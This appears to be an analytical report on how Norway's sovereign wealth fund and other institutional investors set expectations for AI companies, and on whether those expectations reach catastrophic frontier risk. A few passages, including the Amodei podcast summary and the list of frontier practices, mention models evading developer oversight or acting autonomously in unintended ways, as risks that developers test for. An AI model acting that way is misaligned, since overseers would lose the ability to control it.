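# What Norges Bank and other large investors expect of AI companies on responsible AI

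## The investors, what they own and how they press companies

Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and the firms that manage money for them own much of the stock of the listed companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these investors have published documents on how they think these companies, and the far larger number that only use AI, should behave. The best known, *Responsible artificial intelligence* (August 2023), sets out the view of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, wrote it. Legal & General's asset management business (L&G), the service EOS at Federated Hermes (EOS) and Railpen, which runs the pension schemes of Britain's railway workers, have also published documents.

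Investors call this kind of work stewardship, meaning that they use their rights and influence to change how companies behave. On AI, stewardship has mostly dealt with issues such as bias, privacy and board competence. It is much less clear whether it extends to catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That depends partly on who these investors are and what they can do to a company that ignores them.

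Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) works for a single owner, the Norwegian state. It manages the Government Pension Fund Global ("the fund"), which holds the state's savings from oil and gas. According to NBIM's *The investments*, part of its reporting for the first half of 2026, the Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the fund, Norges Bank (the central bank) manages it on the ministry's behalf, and the bank's Executive Board has delegated the daily work to NBIM. The industry calls an investor an asset owner if it invests for its own beneficiaries and an asset manager if it invests for clients, and NBIM is an asset owner's in-house manager.

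L&G is an asset manager that invests for pension schemes and many other clients. It invests much of this money through index funds, which hold every company in a market index in proportion to its weight. EOS does not manage money. It meets companies on behalf of institutional clients and recommends how those clients should vote. The clients keep their shares and make the final decision, so EOS's recommendations affect votes only to the extent that clients follow them.

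### What the fund owns

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a little less than in June, when it was worth about $2.3 trillion. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017), a web page that NBIM keeps up to date, it has small stakes in about 7,100 companies and owns on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world, which makes it the world's largest single investor. In 2023 Reuters gave the same 1.5%, spread over more than 9,200 companies.

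At the end of June 2026, the fund's twelve largest shareholdings were all in technology. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI, was the largest at 612 billion kroner. Apple (522 billion), Alphabet (499 billion), Microsoft (347 billion), the chipmaker TSMC (332 billion) and Amazon (315 billion) followed, and Meta was eleventh at 169 billion. The twelve were worth roughly 3,760 billion kroner in total, a sixth of the fund. A sharp fall in AI shares would hit the fund very hard, as Tangen said in NTB's *Tangen* (2026).

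These holdings are worth huge sums but carry only a small share of the votes. The fund owned 1.17% of Alphabet and 1.27% of Microsoft, according to a Chinese market report, 金融界's *挪威主权财富基金披露持有12.2亿美元SpaceX股份* (2026).

### Which frontier developers shareholders can reach

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft develop their own advanced models and have long been publicly traded, so any of these investors can write to them, meet them and vote at their annual meetings. But special shares with extra votes give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and give Larry Page and Sergey Brin together about half the votes at Alphabet. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

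SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined the Nasdaq exchange in June 2026. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund holds $1.2 bln stake in SpaceX* (2026) reported that the fund held 0.05% of the company at the end of that month, worth $1.22 billion. This is much smaller than its stake in Microsoft, probably because of the terms of the listing. SpaceX planned to sell $75 billion of shares at a valuation of $1,750 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *SpaceX børsnoteres* (2026), so only about 4% of the company was on offer. Index providers generally weight a company by the shares that trade freely, and 4% of a normal 1.2% stake is about 0.05%. Before the listing, Tangen said that the fund stays fairly close to global indices and would probably have to buy shares, according to NTB's *Nicolai Tangen*. The purchase therefore reveals little about what NBIM thinks of xAI's safety practices. It also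 gives the fund little influence, because Elon Musk controls more than 80% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026).

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Whether the fund owns any shares is not yet public, because its latest list of holdings dates from 30 June. It very likely will own some, because funds that track an index generally have to buy whatever joins it, and *Anthropic im MSCI World* (Mayerhofer, 2026) describes the company's coming entry into two large families of indices. Some asset owners invested while Anthropic was still private. One was the Danish pension fund PKA, whose stake rose sharply in value in a single day's trading, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics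 børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026). An early investor can make requests of a company before it has thousands of other shareholders, though B.T. did not report whether PKA set any conditions.

OpenAI remains unlisted. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the listing in the first half of 2027. The fund's portfolio consists of listed shares, bonds, real estate and renewable energy infrastructure, so for now NBIM can press OpenAI only indirectly, through listed companies that have invested in it, such as its business partner Microsoft. This gives NBIM little influence, because Microsoft's shareholders can ask how it oversees the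 partnership but have no vote on what OpenAI trains or releases.

### From a published view to a sale

Investors can press companies in several ways, some much more forceful than others. NBIM documents its methods more fully than most investors do, so it is the main example here.

The mildest way for an investor to press companies is to publish its view, which commits it to nothing further. NBIM did this with its 2023 text on AI.

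A formal expectation document carries more weight than a view, at least on paper. NBIM has issued these documents since 2008, and Norges Bank Investment Management's *Expectation documents* lists eight subjects: tax and transparency, corruption, climate change, nature, children's rights, human rights more broadly, and the treatment of workers and of consumers. There is no document on AI. In a policy on responsible investment last updated in February 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management (2011) undertakes to consider voting against a board, or filing its own shareholder proposal, where companies fail to meet its "expectations and positions". (A shareholder proposal is a resolution that shareholders put to the annual meeting, and it usually does not bind the company.) The policy also allows for publication in other formats, and nothing in it stops NBIM from voting on the basis of a view alone.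 Still, a company that disregards the AI view has to guess how NBIM will respond, whereas NBIM has said what it may do if a company disregards the climate document.

Engagement means meetings and letters in which the investor asks for a change. NBIM held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of 2026 and raised governance or sustainability in 43% of them, most often capital management, climate change and human capital. On AI, it had shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). Sending a board a document is about the lightest form of engagement, and its effect depends on the conversations that follow, which are mostly private.

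Investors can press companies through their votes, which are public. They can support a shareholder proposal that the board opposes or vote against a director's re-election, which is a more personal rebuke. NBIM voted on 75,757 resolutions in the first half of 2026. Its policy rules out collaborating with other investors on votes, which is a handicap for a holder of 1.2% because it cannot assemble a majority. It can still influence other investors by announcing its votes early, and it aims to publish its voting instructions five days before each meeting.

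As a last resort, NBIM may sell its shares in a company whose mismanagement threatens its long-term value, if other tools seem unlikely to work. The threat to sell is not very credible for the largest AI companies, because the Ministry of Finance limits how far the fund may stray from its benchmark index. Alphabet alone makes up about 2% of the fund, so selling it would be a large departure from the index. A sale also ends the seller's right to vote and passes the shares to somebody who may care less about the problem.

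Exclusion on ethical grounds is a separate procedure under guidelines from the ministry, and it is now largely suspended. The current guidelines are temporary. NBIM's policy describes how Norges Bank can lift an exclusion under them, but not how it can impose a new one. A committee that the government appointed in November 2025 had until 15 October 2026 to report on the whole ethical framework.

L&G and EOS have fewer ways to escalate. L&G's index funds have to hold the companies in their indexes, and EOS has no shares to sell. About the strongest step L&G can take is to vote against directors, and about the strongest EOS can take is to recommend such a vote.

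### Why an investor would care about harm to others

The usual case for investors taking an interest in large-scale harm is the universal owner argument. Suppose an investor owns the same fraction *s* of every listed company, and one of them, an AI developer, can gain *g* by skipping a safeguard, which imposes an expected loss *c* on all the others. An investor who holds that fraction of the developer alone gains *s* × *g*. The universal owner gets *s* × (*g* − *c*), which is a loss whenever *c* is larger than *g*. With a 1.5% stake, a gain of $1 billion for the developer and an expected loss of $5 billion elsewhere, the universal owner gains $15 million on the developer and has an expected loss of $75 million on its other holdings. It should therefore want the safeguard, even though the developer's other shareholders may not.

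Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) reasons similarly about itself. It wrote in *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2023* (2024) that, as a global investor, its success depends on the world economy. Its policy treats sustainable economic growth as decisive for the fund's long-term return.

The argument is sound but has limits when applied to AI. If a safeguard slows the whole industry, the fund loses returns from Nvidia, TSMC and every company that hoped to use the delayed model, as well as from the developer, and those are its largest positions. The argument counts harm only when it lowers the value of companies, and a great many people could die without share prices falling in proportion. There is also a free-rider problem, because an investor that campaigns for safer AI pays for the whole campaign and receives 1.5% of the benefit.

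A more basic objection is that these institutions manage other people's money. Fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the interests of clients or beneficiaries, ties them to financial returns. On this view, a manager who reduces a company's profit for the sake of public safety is spending money that isn't theirs. NBIM operates under a government mandate rather than a duty to a pension scheme's members, but it faces a similar constraint. Under its policy, the purpose of responsible investment is to protect long-term value and reduce financial risk.

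The reply is that the duty covers the whole portfolio over its whole life. A catastrophe that wrecked the economy would wreck returns too, so a long-term investor who ignores the possibility is neglecting the duty. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue this way when they explain why AI matters to "a long-term financial investor" and warn of "severe and uncharted risks". On this view, the duty permits concern about catastrophe if the investor can connect it to returns. That connection is easy to make in general but hard to make for a vote at a particular company, because the cost of a safeguard is visible this year, while the harm it prevents is improbable and hard to price. Investors are therefore probably more comfortable asking for good risk management than for a specific limit on one model.

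### Four questions for every text

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. A company can have an exemplary record on bias and privacy and do nothing about it. The practices that bear on it directly are fairly well known, and several developers already follow some of them, so an investor who wanted to ask for them would not have to invent anything:

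- Tests for dangerous capabilities, e.g. whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or evade its developer's oversight.
- A frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The useful ones set thresholds in advance, so that a given test result triggers a given safeguard.
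- Protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.
- Incident reporting, meaning that the developer tells the authorities, and where possible the public, when something has gone seriously wrong.
- Conditions for halting, stated beforehand, under which the developer will stop training or withdraw a model.

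An investor's document can be relevant to these without mentioning them, and one that does mention catastrophe may contain no requests, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each document.

1. Does it name catastrophic harm? Phrases like "severe risks" or "impact on society" leave the reader to decide how severe, so they count for less than a mention of mass casualties or loss of control.
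2. Does it ask for safeguards general enough to cover catastrophic harm? A request that boards oversee all material AI risks would do. This is the easiest test to pass, since a company can satisfy such a request without ever considering the worst cases.
3. Does it ask for a practice specific to frontier developers, such as those listed above? A bank that uses a chatbot has no use for a threshold on biological weapons, and a text written for thousands of companies at once will tend to leave such things out.
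4. Does it state a consequence for failing, such as a vote against a director? Without one, a company that falls short learns only that its shareholder is disappointed.

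## What the published documents ask of AI companies

Norges Bank Investment Management published two documents that deal with AI in August 2023, and they differ in status. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, dated 15 August, is listed under "Our views", while the document on consumers, published on 16 August, is a formal expectation document. The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023), a Reuters story, described the consumer document as having "a heavy focus on AI".

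That is an exaggeration. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests* covers product safety, marketing and data, for companies that sell anything from food to loans. Four of its seven bullet points on data mention AI, and it refers readers to the view for more. Reuters probably read the two documents together, because it also reported that companies must explain why they are developing an AI system, a request that appears only in the view.

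The short passage still matters because NBIM has said that it may vote against boards that fall short of its expectations. One bullet point asks for "additional controls and appropriate safeguards" where AI can pose "particularly severe risks to people or society". The view has almost the same clause, and no other clause in either document is as relevant to catastrophic risk. The consumer document also asks every company to reduce the harm from foreseeable misuse by third parties. A chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen would be a clear case, although the bullet point's only examples are digital dependency and childhood obesity.

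### What NBIM asks for

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho address every company that develops or uses AI, but they think those that develop or own AI systems have "a particular responsibility". Their requests fall into three areas: board accountability, transparency and explainability, and risk management.

Board accountability means directors answer for how the company develops and uses AI. They should weigh the benefits of deploying AI competitively against the risks, including those to wider society, and have expertise in proportion to the company's exposure. They should oversee an AI policy that follows recognised standards, such as the OECD's AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

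Under transparency and explainability, a company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems and how they "align with human values and intent". It should give auditors, regulators or other trusted third parties enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content, and should have a remedy if it harms them.

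The longest part of NBIM's document covers risk management. NBIM expects companies to identify and reduce risks to business, people and society, protect privacy and security, prevent discrimination and keep effective human control. It expects them to evaluate the limits of their systems and what would happen if a system failed. Systems that can pose particularly severe risks are expected to have extra controls. NBIM also wants outsiders to verify AI systems and risk processes, with regular audits afterward. The rest of this part covers misinformation, biased data and people in vulnerable situations, such as children.

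### Which of these clauses could cover catastrophic harm

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho mention "severe and uncharted risks", but no request depends on the phrase. The examples they give after it are privacy, security, personal freedom, discrimination and large-scale misinformation, deception or manipulation. "Uncharted" is vague enough to include either engineered pandemics or lawsuits.

The clause on extra controls is much better. It covers development as well as deployment, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release, for instance if someone steals its weights. But NBIM doesn't define "particularly severe", name any controls or say who decides. The clause also covers risks to "business outcomes", so it applies both to a bank whose lending model might lose it a lot of money and to a developer whose model might help with a biological weapon.

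Alignment with "human values and intent" is close to how AI safety researchers describe their central problem, which is getting a very capable system to do what people want. But NBIM asks only for an explanation, so a company could answer with its list of principles and an outline of its training. A truthful answer from a frontier developer would also include the times its model did not act as intended in testing. An investor could reasonably use this clause to press for that information, and the clause is probably the best basis in the document for asking about loss of control.

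Independent verification is the most demanding request because it covers the AI systems themselves as well as the paperwork. Its value depends on what the verifier checks. An auditor can certify that a company has an orderly process for managing AI even if no one has tested whether its model can carry out a cyberattack.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho take almost no position on an international oversight body. They note that many experts and companies consider such a body suitable, and they expect the fund to benefit from comprehensive regulation, clear safety standards and certainty about liability. They ask companies to engage "constructively and transparently" with regulators, which a developer could do while openly opposing the body.

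In a closing section on developments to watch, NBIM said it expected its view to evolve with the risks. The wording seems not to have changed since, although AI models have changed a great deal. *AI Stewardship in Motion*, a February 2026 brief by the American shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, still quoted it as what NBIM expects of companies.

### Where other investors mention the worst cases

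Among these investors, only L&G explicitly mentions catastrophe. Its asset manager, then called LGIM, published a *CIO autumn update* in 2023 with a chapter on safe AI by John Hoeppner, its head of US stewardship. Hoeppner begins by writing that AI "raises the prospect of cataclysmic risks for humanity".

The rest of his chapter is about other risks, including data privacy, regulatory compliance, critical infrastructure, workforce changes, intellectual property and trust in information. His expectations are sensible and fairly concrete, but the sentence on cataclysm adds nothing to them. A company should name a board member or committee accountable for AI, educate its board on AI risks at least once a year, assess the safety of its products and tell customers when it uses AI. It should also identify its high-risk systems and "describe current or future mitigation efforts", so a plan is enough.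 Companies with high-risk systems should "consider" third-party assessments, which is weaker than NBIM's request for verification.

L&G scrutinises companies that make AI systems more than companies that use them. This distinction is right for frontier AI, but L&G's reason for it is that makers "will have more AI-related liabilities". A company's liabilities can be much smaller than the danger it creates. L&G promises to escalate its engagement with companies that fall short, but doesn't say how. Hoeppner admitted that L&G would at first struggle to tell which companies were meeting the expectations, because they disclosed so little. He too expected his list to change, and Majority Action also quoted L&G's 2023 version as current.

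EOS's *Investors' Expectations on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance* (Chow, Frame and colleagues, 2019) sets out six principles: trust, transparency, action (to avoid unintended consequences), integrity, accountability and safety. The safety principle puts human safety above profit, with water, electricity, healthcare and self-driving vehicles as examples.

Most of their analysis concerns bias, which they divide into three kinds. Input bias lies in the data, process bias comes from the people who build and test a model, and outcome bias lies in the effects of the results on the world. One example is a lender that uses American ZIP codes to judge creditworthiness. ZIP codes often reflect segregation, so the data carry information about ethnicity, and the model's lending recommendations may lead to unfair lending.

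Chow and colleagues reasoned that companies seldom set out to do harm, so most harm should come from biases in data, processes and model design. That was a reasonable account of AI in 2019, but it leaves out cases where a model works as designed and helps someone who wants to kill people. Loss of control does not fit easily into it either.

In 2022 EOS moved AI under the heading of digital rights, meaning "human rights specific to digital products and services". It asked companies to protect privacy and free expression, limit harm to society, especially to children, disclose what they use algorithms for and how these work, give users a choice, and remove unintended bias. Hermes' *Governance Principles*, which EOS published in 2025, is much broader. It adds energy, water and jobs to that list, and recommends third-party audits, an ethics committee chaired by a board member, and executive pay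 that depends partly on digital governance targets.

The 2025 paper contains one sentence on artificial general intelligence, which EOS describes as AI that surpasses human abilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks. EOS cites it, along with commercial quantum computing, as a reason to set up good governance early, but makes no request of companies about it.

EOS also asks companies to establish "no-go areas", meaning technologies and uses that a company considers unethical or unacceptably risky. Its examples are chatbots that pass as human, unlabelled deepfakes and real-time facial recognition in public places. These limit how a company uses a technology, whereas a frontier safety framework starts from what tests show a model can do. A no-go area could also be a much stronger commitment. For example, a developer might declare that it will not train a model past a certain capability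 without certain safeguards, which would be a condition for halting. Each company draws its own lines, and EOS promises a trusted brand and less regulatory trouble as the benefits.

Hermes's sector pages discuss social media feeds, human rights assessments and age limits for technology companies, and mostly bias for banks and healthcare companies. EOS asks companies to prepare for "unlikely but plausible scenarios with extreme consequences", but only for breaches of their own computer systems. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a review of the dangers of general-purpose AI, for the finding that AI models are good at spotting software vulnerabilities, and suggests that companies use these models for defence.

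### Newer documents and the threat of a vote

Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability in 2025, covers only short- and medium-term risks, on the grounds that AI's long-term capabilities and risks are "virtually unknown". Railpen commits to monitoring longer-term developments and engaging on them. The paper's overview lists ten kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and physical safety, and all its examples had already happened or been demonstrated by researchers.

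Still, some of Railpen's requests are closer to frontier safety practice than anything in NBIM's view. Railpen says companies should disclose AI incidents promptly. It also includes a principle from other guidance that calls for ways to override or decommission machines that behave undesirably.

Railpen also makes the clearest threat. Under its 2025 voting policy, which Majority Action reproduces, Railpen will consider voting against the responsible director if a company fails to meet its expectations and there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. That rule is reasonable for bias or privacy, but it has an obvious flaw for catastrophic risk, because the vote comes after the harm. Public pension funds in San Francisco and Vermont have similar rules that depend on harm to shareholders. Even these rules are unusual in the United States, where Majority Action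 found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds.

Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations* (2026) is the newest of these documents and has separate lists for companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it. Frontier safety practices would fit most naturally in the developer list, but eight of its fifteen expectations are environmental, and the other seven largely repeat what Royal London asks of deployers, such as ethical principles, board oversight and testing. Royal London also expects developers to publish the key risks and limitations of each product and to write limits on use into their contracts with customers. It expects any company to explain what happened and what it has changed after a significant controversy.

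The published documents do not mention catastrophic risk. Royal London cites the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but only for a study of the labour market. Royal London scores companies red, amber or green and refers to shareholder voting only in general terms.

### The four questions applied

| Document | Names catastrophic harm? | Asks for general safeguards? | Asks for a frontier practice? | States a consequence? |
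|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBIM's view, 2023: Tangen and Smith Ihenacho | No, only "severe and uncharted risks" | Yes: extra controls, independent verification | No | No |
| *Consumer interests*, 2023: Norges Bank Investment Management | No | Yes: extra controls, foreseeable misuse | No | Possible vote against the board, under NBIM's general policy |
| L&G, 2023: LGIM | Yes: "cataclysmic risks for humanity" | Yes: safety assessments, mitigation for high-risk systems | No | Escalation, no steps named |
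| EOS, 2019: Chow and colleagues | Not in its six principles | Yes: human safety before profit | Not in its six principles | Not in its six principles |
| EOS digital rights principles, 2022 | Not among its core expectations | Yes: AI governance and policies | Not among its core expectations | Not among its core expectations |
| EOS, 2025: Hermes | No, one mention of artificial general intelligence | Yes: audits, no-go areas | No | No |
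| Railpen's report and voting policy, 2025: Railpen | No, sets long-term risks aside | Yes: board oversight, audits | Partly: incident disclosure | Possible vote against a director after egregious harm |
| Royal London, 2026: Royal London Asset Management | No | Yes: testing, limits on use | Partly: public account of controversies | Mentions voting, no trigger |

### Whether general clauses are enough

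All these investors ask for general safeguards, and none asks for tests of dangerous capabilities or for thresholds. There are reasons to keep documents for thousands of companies this general. Mass deaths are clearly a "particularly severe" risk, so NBIM may see no need to mention them explicitly. A list of specific tests would soon be out of date, while a request for controls in proportion to the risk becomes more demanding as models become more dangerous. Railpen also concedes that stewardship staff will rarely be AI experts, so any threshold they wrote for biological weapons might be a bad one.

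The objection is that a developer can satisfy such clauses without any frontier safety practice. Suppose a listed developer is about to release a frontier model and wants to comply with NBIM's view. It would have to show roughly the following:

1. Its board oversees AI risk, has the expertise to do so and has reviewed a policy in line with the OECD and UNESCO texts.
2. It can explain how it designed, trained and tested the model, and how the model aligns with human values and intent.
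3. It has evaluated the model's limitations and the consequences of failure.
4. It has considered whether the model can pose particularly severe risks and, if so, has added controls.
5. An independent party has verified the model and the risk process, and will audit them regularly.

The company could sincerely do all this while considering only bias, privacy and false answers. It might decide that harmful advice to children is the most severe risk, and add age checks and human review of worrying conversations. An auditor might then confirm that it follows its own procedures. The company could reasonably claim to have met every request without testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and without setting any conditions under which it would stop.

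The request for extra controls can reasonably be read as requiring tests, because a company cannot know whether its model poses a risk of mass casualties without testing for it. On that reading, this company has misread the request, and a competent verifier should notice the missing test. The request would also cover some safeguards, and NBIM's general request for security could cover the protection of model weights. But neither implies thresholds set in advance, incident reports or conditions for halting, because a company can add controls without any of them.

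The argument also depends on companies guessing what investors mean, and the examples in these documents would mostly lead them to think of deepfakes, bias and children. Such documents can be specific. Royal London Asset Management wants developers to match their electricity use with carbon-free sources hour by hour, and to reach net-zero emissions from electricity by 2040. Hermes discusses what share of its maximum power an AI chip should run at. Asking whether a developer has a frontier safety framework and follows it would take little expertise by comparison.

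The objection therefore seems stronger than the defence. The general clauses are useful mainly to an investor who already wants to raise catastrophic risk. NBIM could quote its clause on particularly severe risks to Alphabet and ask which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, but the clause does not require Alphabet to raise the subject first.

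## What Nicolai Tangen and his colleagues have said in public

NBIM will raise catastrophic risk with a developer only if somebody at NBIM wants to, and its leaders' public remarks are some evidence of whether anybody does. Tangen talks about AI often and rather loosely. When he calls it frightening, he could mean at least three things: that it will harm people who use it or are subject to its decisions, that it will lose the fund a great deal of money, or that it could do catastrophic harm to humanity. A shareholder would respond to each differently. It might ask for better explanations of loan decisions in the first case and diversify its portfolio in the second, but neither would help prevent an engineered pandemic.

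### The call for rules in 2023

In April 2023 Tangen told the Financial Times that governments should hurry to regulate AI. "We are not seeing a pipeline of regulation coming yet," he said, according to *Norway’s $1.4tn wealth fund calls for state regulation of AI*, Today in the Markets' repost of the article. Aaj News carried Reuters' summary of the article on 28 April as *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund chief seeks state regulation of AI* (2023). The complaint was an odd one to make about Europe since, as the Financial Times pointed out, the EU was already drafting its AI rules.

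Tangen wanted rules on how companies use AI and said the fund would publish its own standards that August. He was also "super excited by AI" and wanted it to help make the fund 10% more efficient within a year, partly by cutting unnecessary trades. The newspaper mentioned worries about superintelligent computers only as background and did not quote Tangen on them.

In June, Tangen again expressed both enthusiasm and unease about AI. Thier (2023), in *The CEO who manages one of the world’s biggest sovereign wealth funds*, reported that Tangen advised business leaders to force themselves to use AI, with help from younger colleagues if necessary. Tangen compared the moment to being on Apollo 11, exciting but "a bit scary".

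In August, when NBIM published its two documents, Tangen told Reuters that a company that ignored AI "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons". In the same story, which The Star carried, Smith Ihenacho illustrated the need for explainability with somebody who has been refused a loan and wants to ask the company how its algorithm works. NBIM planned to concentrate on healthcare, finance and large technology companies because their use of AI would affect consumers most.

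Smith Ihenacho also made the most ambitious claim about what investors can do. In July 2023 American AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. She called such self-regulation "a good start" but said that there were "no proper regulations in place yet", which left room for investors to "fill the gap". She said NBIM had already discussed AI with the large American technology companies and would go on doing so. She saw this work as a partial substitute for missing law, which is more than NBIM claims in its documents. An investor with about 1% of the votes can't fill much of that gap, because it can't fine a company or forbid a product as a regulator can.

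### Boards, and a rocket that might not return

Tangen also bluntly criticised company directors that summer. "Boards are absolutely not on top of this," he told the Financial Times. The Next Web (2023) quoted the remark on 17 August, two days after the date on NBIM's view. It also appears in a later Financial Times piece, which Slashdot's *Norway's Oil Fund Is Sending a Message To Companies on AI* (2023) excerpted in early September. Tangen extended his space metaphor in that piece: "We hope we're in Apollo 11, not Challenger." Challenger, an American space shuttle, broke apart after its launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

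This is the closest he came in 2023 to picturing a disaster. He didn't say who was in the rocket. It could be humanity, or it could be companies that adopt AI in a hurry, and the rest of the excerpt is about what boards should do. The remark shows little more than that he thought AI could go badly wrong.

Tangen's remarks about voting are more useful. According to Slashdot's excerpt, the fund could vote against companies that do nothing. The Next Web reported a much firmer threat, that it *would* vote against companies without AI expertise on their boards, but the excerpt is closer to the original and probably more reliable. NBIM's view states no consequence, so Tangen added one in conversation. The bar is low, though, because a board that had adopted any AI policy could say it had done something.

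Smith Ihenacho was still making the complaint in 2024, when Cyprus Mail reported the fund's position that company boards needed more AI competence. Directors with that competence would be better placed to ask about dangerous capabilities, but they could also apply it to finding uses for chatbots.

### Whether Tangen changed his mind about regulation

A year after calling for rules, Tangen discussed why American companies were outpacing European ones in another interview with the Financial Times. "I'm not saying it's good," he said, but America had a lot of AI and no regulation, while Europe had "no AI and a lot of regulation". Fortune (2024) presented this as an example of Europe creating its own difficulties.

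The remark may not mean that he has gone from wanting regulation to blaming it. In the same sentence, he declined to endorse the American approach. According to Today in the Markets, the complaints about red tape came from American chief executives whose views he was passing on. It is also consistent to want governments to regulate AI and to think that Europe has regulated it badly.

His emphasis changed, however. In 2023 he talked about the lack of rules, and in 2024 about what rules might cost. In a September 2026 letter to the finance ministry, he listed "developments in US technology regulation" among the factors on which many of the fund's largest companies depend, so a shock could hurt much of the index at once. It is reasonable to include this in a letter about financial risk, but strict safety rules for frontier models could be such a shock.

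NBIM has not withdrawn its 2023 view that comprehensive regulation would benefit the fund. Most likely, Tangen still holds roughly the same position but is less keen to press it. An interviewer could check this by asking whether he still wants what he asked for in April 2023.

### What he asked the head of Anthropic

Tangen also hosts a podcast and interviews the heads of large companies. It is meant to teach listeners about the companies the fund owns, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *In Good Company*, although some guests, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, run companies that the fund could not own at the time. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sam Altman CEO of OpenAI* (2023) lists how humans and AI might coexist as one of the themes of his episode. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, discussed how to regulate AI in another episode, *Vice Chair and President of Microsoft*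 (In Good Company with Nicolai Tangen).

The most relevant episode is the June 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024). In a machine-made transcript, some of Tangen's questions run into Amodei's answers, but the speaker is usually obvious.

Tangen began the discussion of safety by suggesting that Amodei used to be "a bit more AI doomsday". Amodei disagreed, saying that the risks and the benefits were both growing and that Anthropic measured its models for catastrophic risk. When Tangen asked what that was, Amodei described two kinds: people misusing models, for example in biology or cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously in ways that nobody intended.

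Tangen then asked how Anthropic tests for misuse, giving the example of a user who asks for a virus that would wipe out everyone on earth. Amodei answered that a single question matters less than whether a model could help somebody through weeks of dangerous work. Outside biosecurity experts had tested each new model and found it better than the last, but not yet a serious concern.

Anthropic tested models for autonomy by checking whether they could train other models, or open cloud computing accounts and use them. Tangen asked how far away this was, and Amodei said perhaps 2025 to 2027. Tangen then asked whether Anthropic would build in "a kill switch". Amodei didn't say yes or no, but talked about understanding what goes on inside models, giving them principles to follow, and blocking and monitoring dangerous requests.

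Tangen then asked Amodei whether companies could regulate themselves, what he thought of the EU's AI Act and California's proposed safety bill, and what the danger was in regulating too early. Amodei thought legislation should come last, after about 80% of companies had adopted a safety practice, to force the other 20% to follow. Tangen also asked how anyone could regulate a technology that had become part of the balance of power between countries.

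These were good questions, and they are the best evidence that NBIM's leadership knows about catastrophic risk. Amodei explained Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a frontier safety framework, to Tangen in some detail. So by the summer of 2024 NBIM's chief executive knew that developers could test for dangerous capabilities and that at least one did. The wording of NBIM's view does not seem to have changed since.

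Still, he asked these questions as a podcast host. When Amodei said that the models had not yet reached a dangerous level, Tangen moved on to autonomy and did not ask what Anthropic would do if one reached that level. The fund had no shares in Anthropic, which was then private, but it owned shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which Tangen introduced as Anthropic's backers. NBIM could have followed up by asking the boards of both companies the same questions, and perhaps it did so privately.

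Tangen may not have come up with all the questions himself, since Norges Bank Investment Management credits a colleague, Kristian Haga, with the background research. Much of the hour was about other things, including productivity, inflation, hiring and who would make the most money from AI.

### The crash he warns about

By 2026 Tangen was more impatient with slow adopters and more worried about share prices. He told the Danish newspaper Børsen that boards should replace a chief executive who doesn't understand AI. He also feared a popular revolt against the technology and expected automated trading to make share prices swing much more. Puls Biznesu ran the interview in Polish in June as *Szef największego funduszu świata o rewolucji AI* (2026).

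In August he gave a speech on how the fund could disappear at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political gathering. According to IPE (2026), he called this "fairly likely" over time, because no country has ever held on to such a fortune. He said one way this could happen was if an AI bubble burst just as a trade war between the United States and China got worse. Businesses and households might then cut debt and spending together, as they did before the depression of the 1930s. He thought a full depression was less likely now because central banks have better tools, but he would not rule it out.

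He said the fund's shares would lose at least 80% of their value in such a crisis. Shares made up 72% of the fund, so that loss alone would reduce the fund's value by about 58%, or some 13,000 billion kroner. Tangen told NTB that different things could once go wrong at different companies, but now a single thing could "torpedo" much of the portfolio.

The formal version of this worry is the letter that Tangen and Ida Wolden Bache, the central bank's governor, sent to the Ministry of Finance on 1 September 2026. The ministry had asked in February about geopolitical risk and about the growing weight of a few companies in the fund's benchmark index. In Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), Bache and Tangen describe two stress tests, which estimate what the fund would lose if things went badly:

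- In the 2024 test, AI companies earn less than investors expect, and the fund loses 18% of its value.
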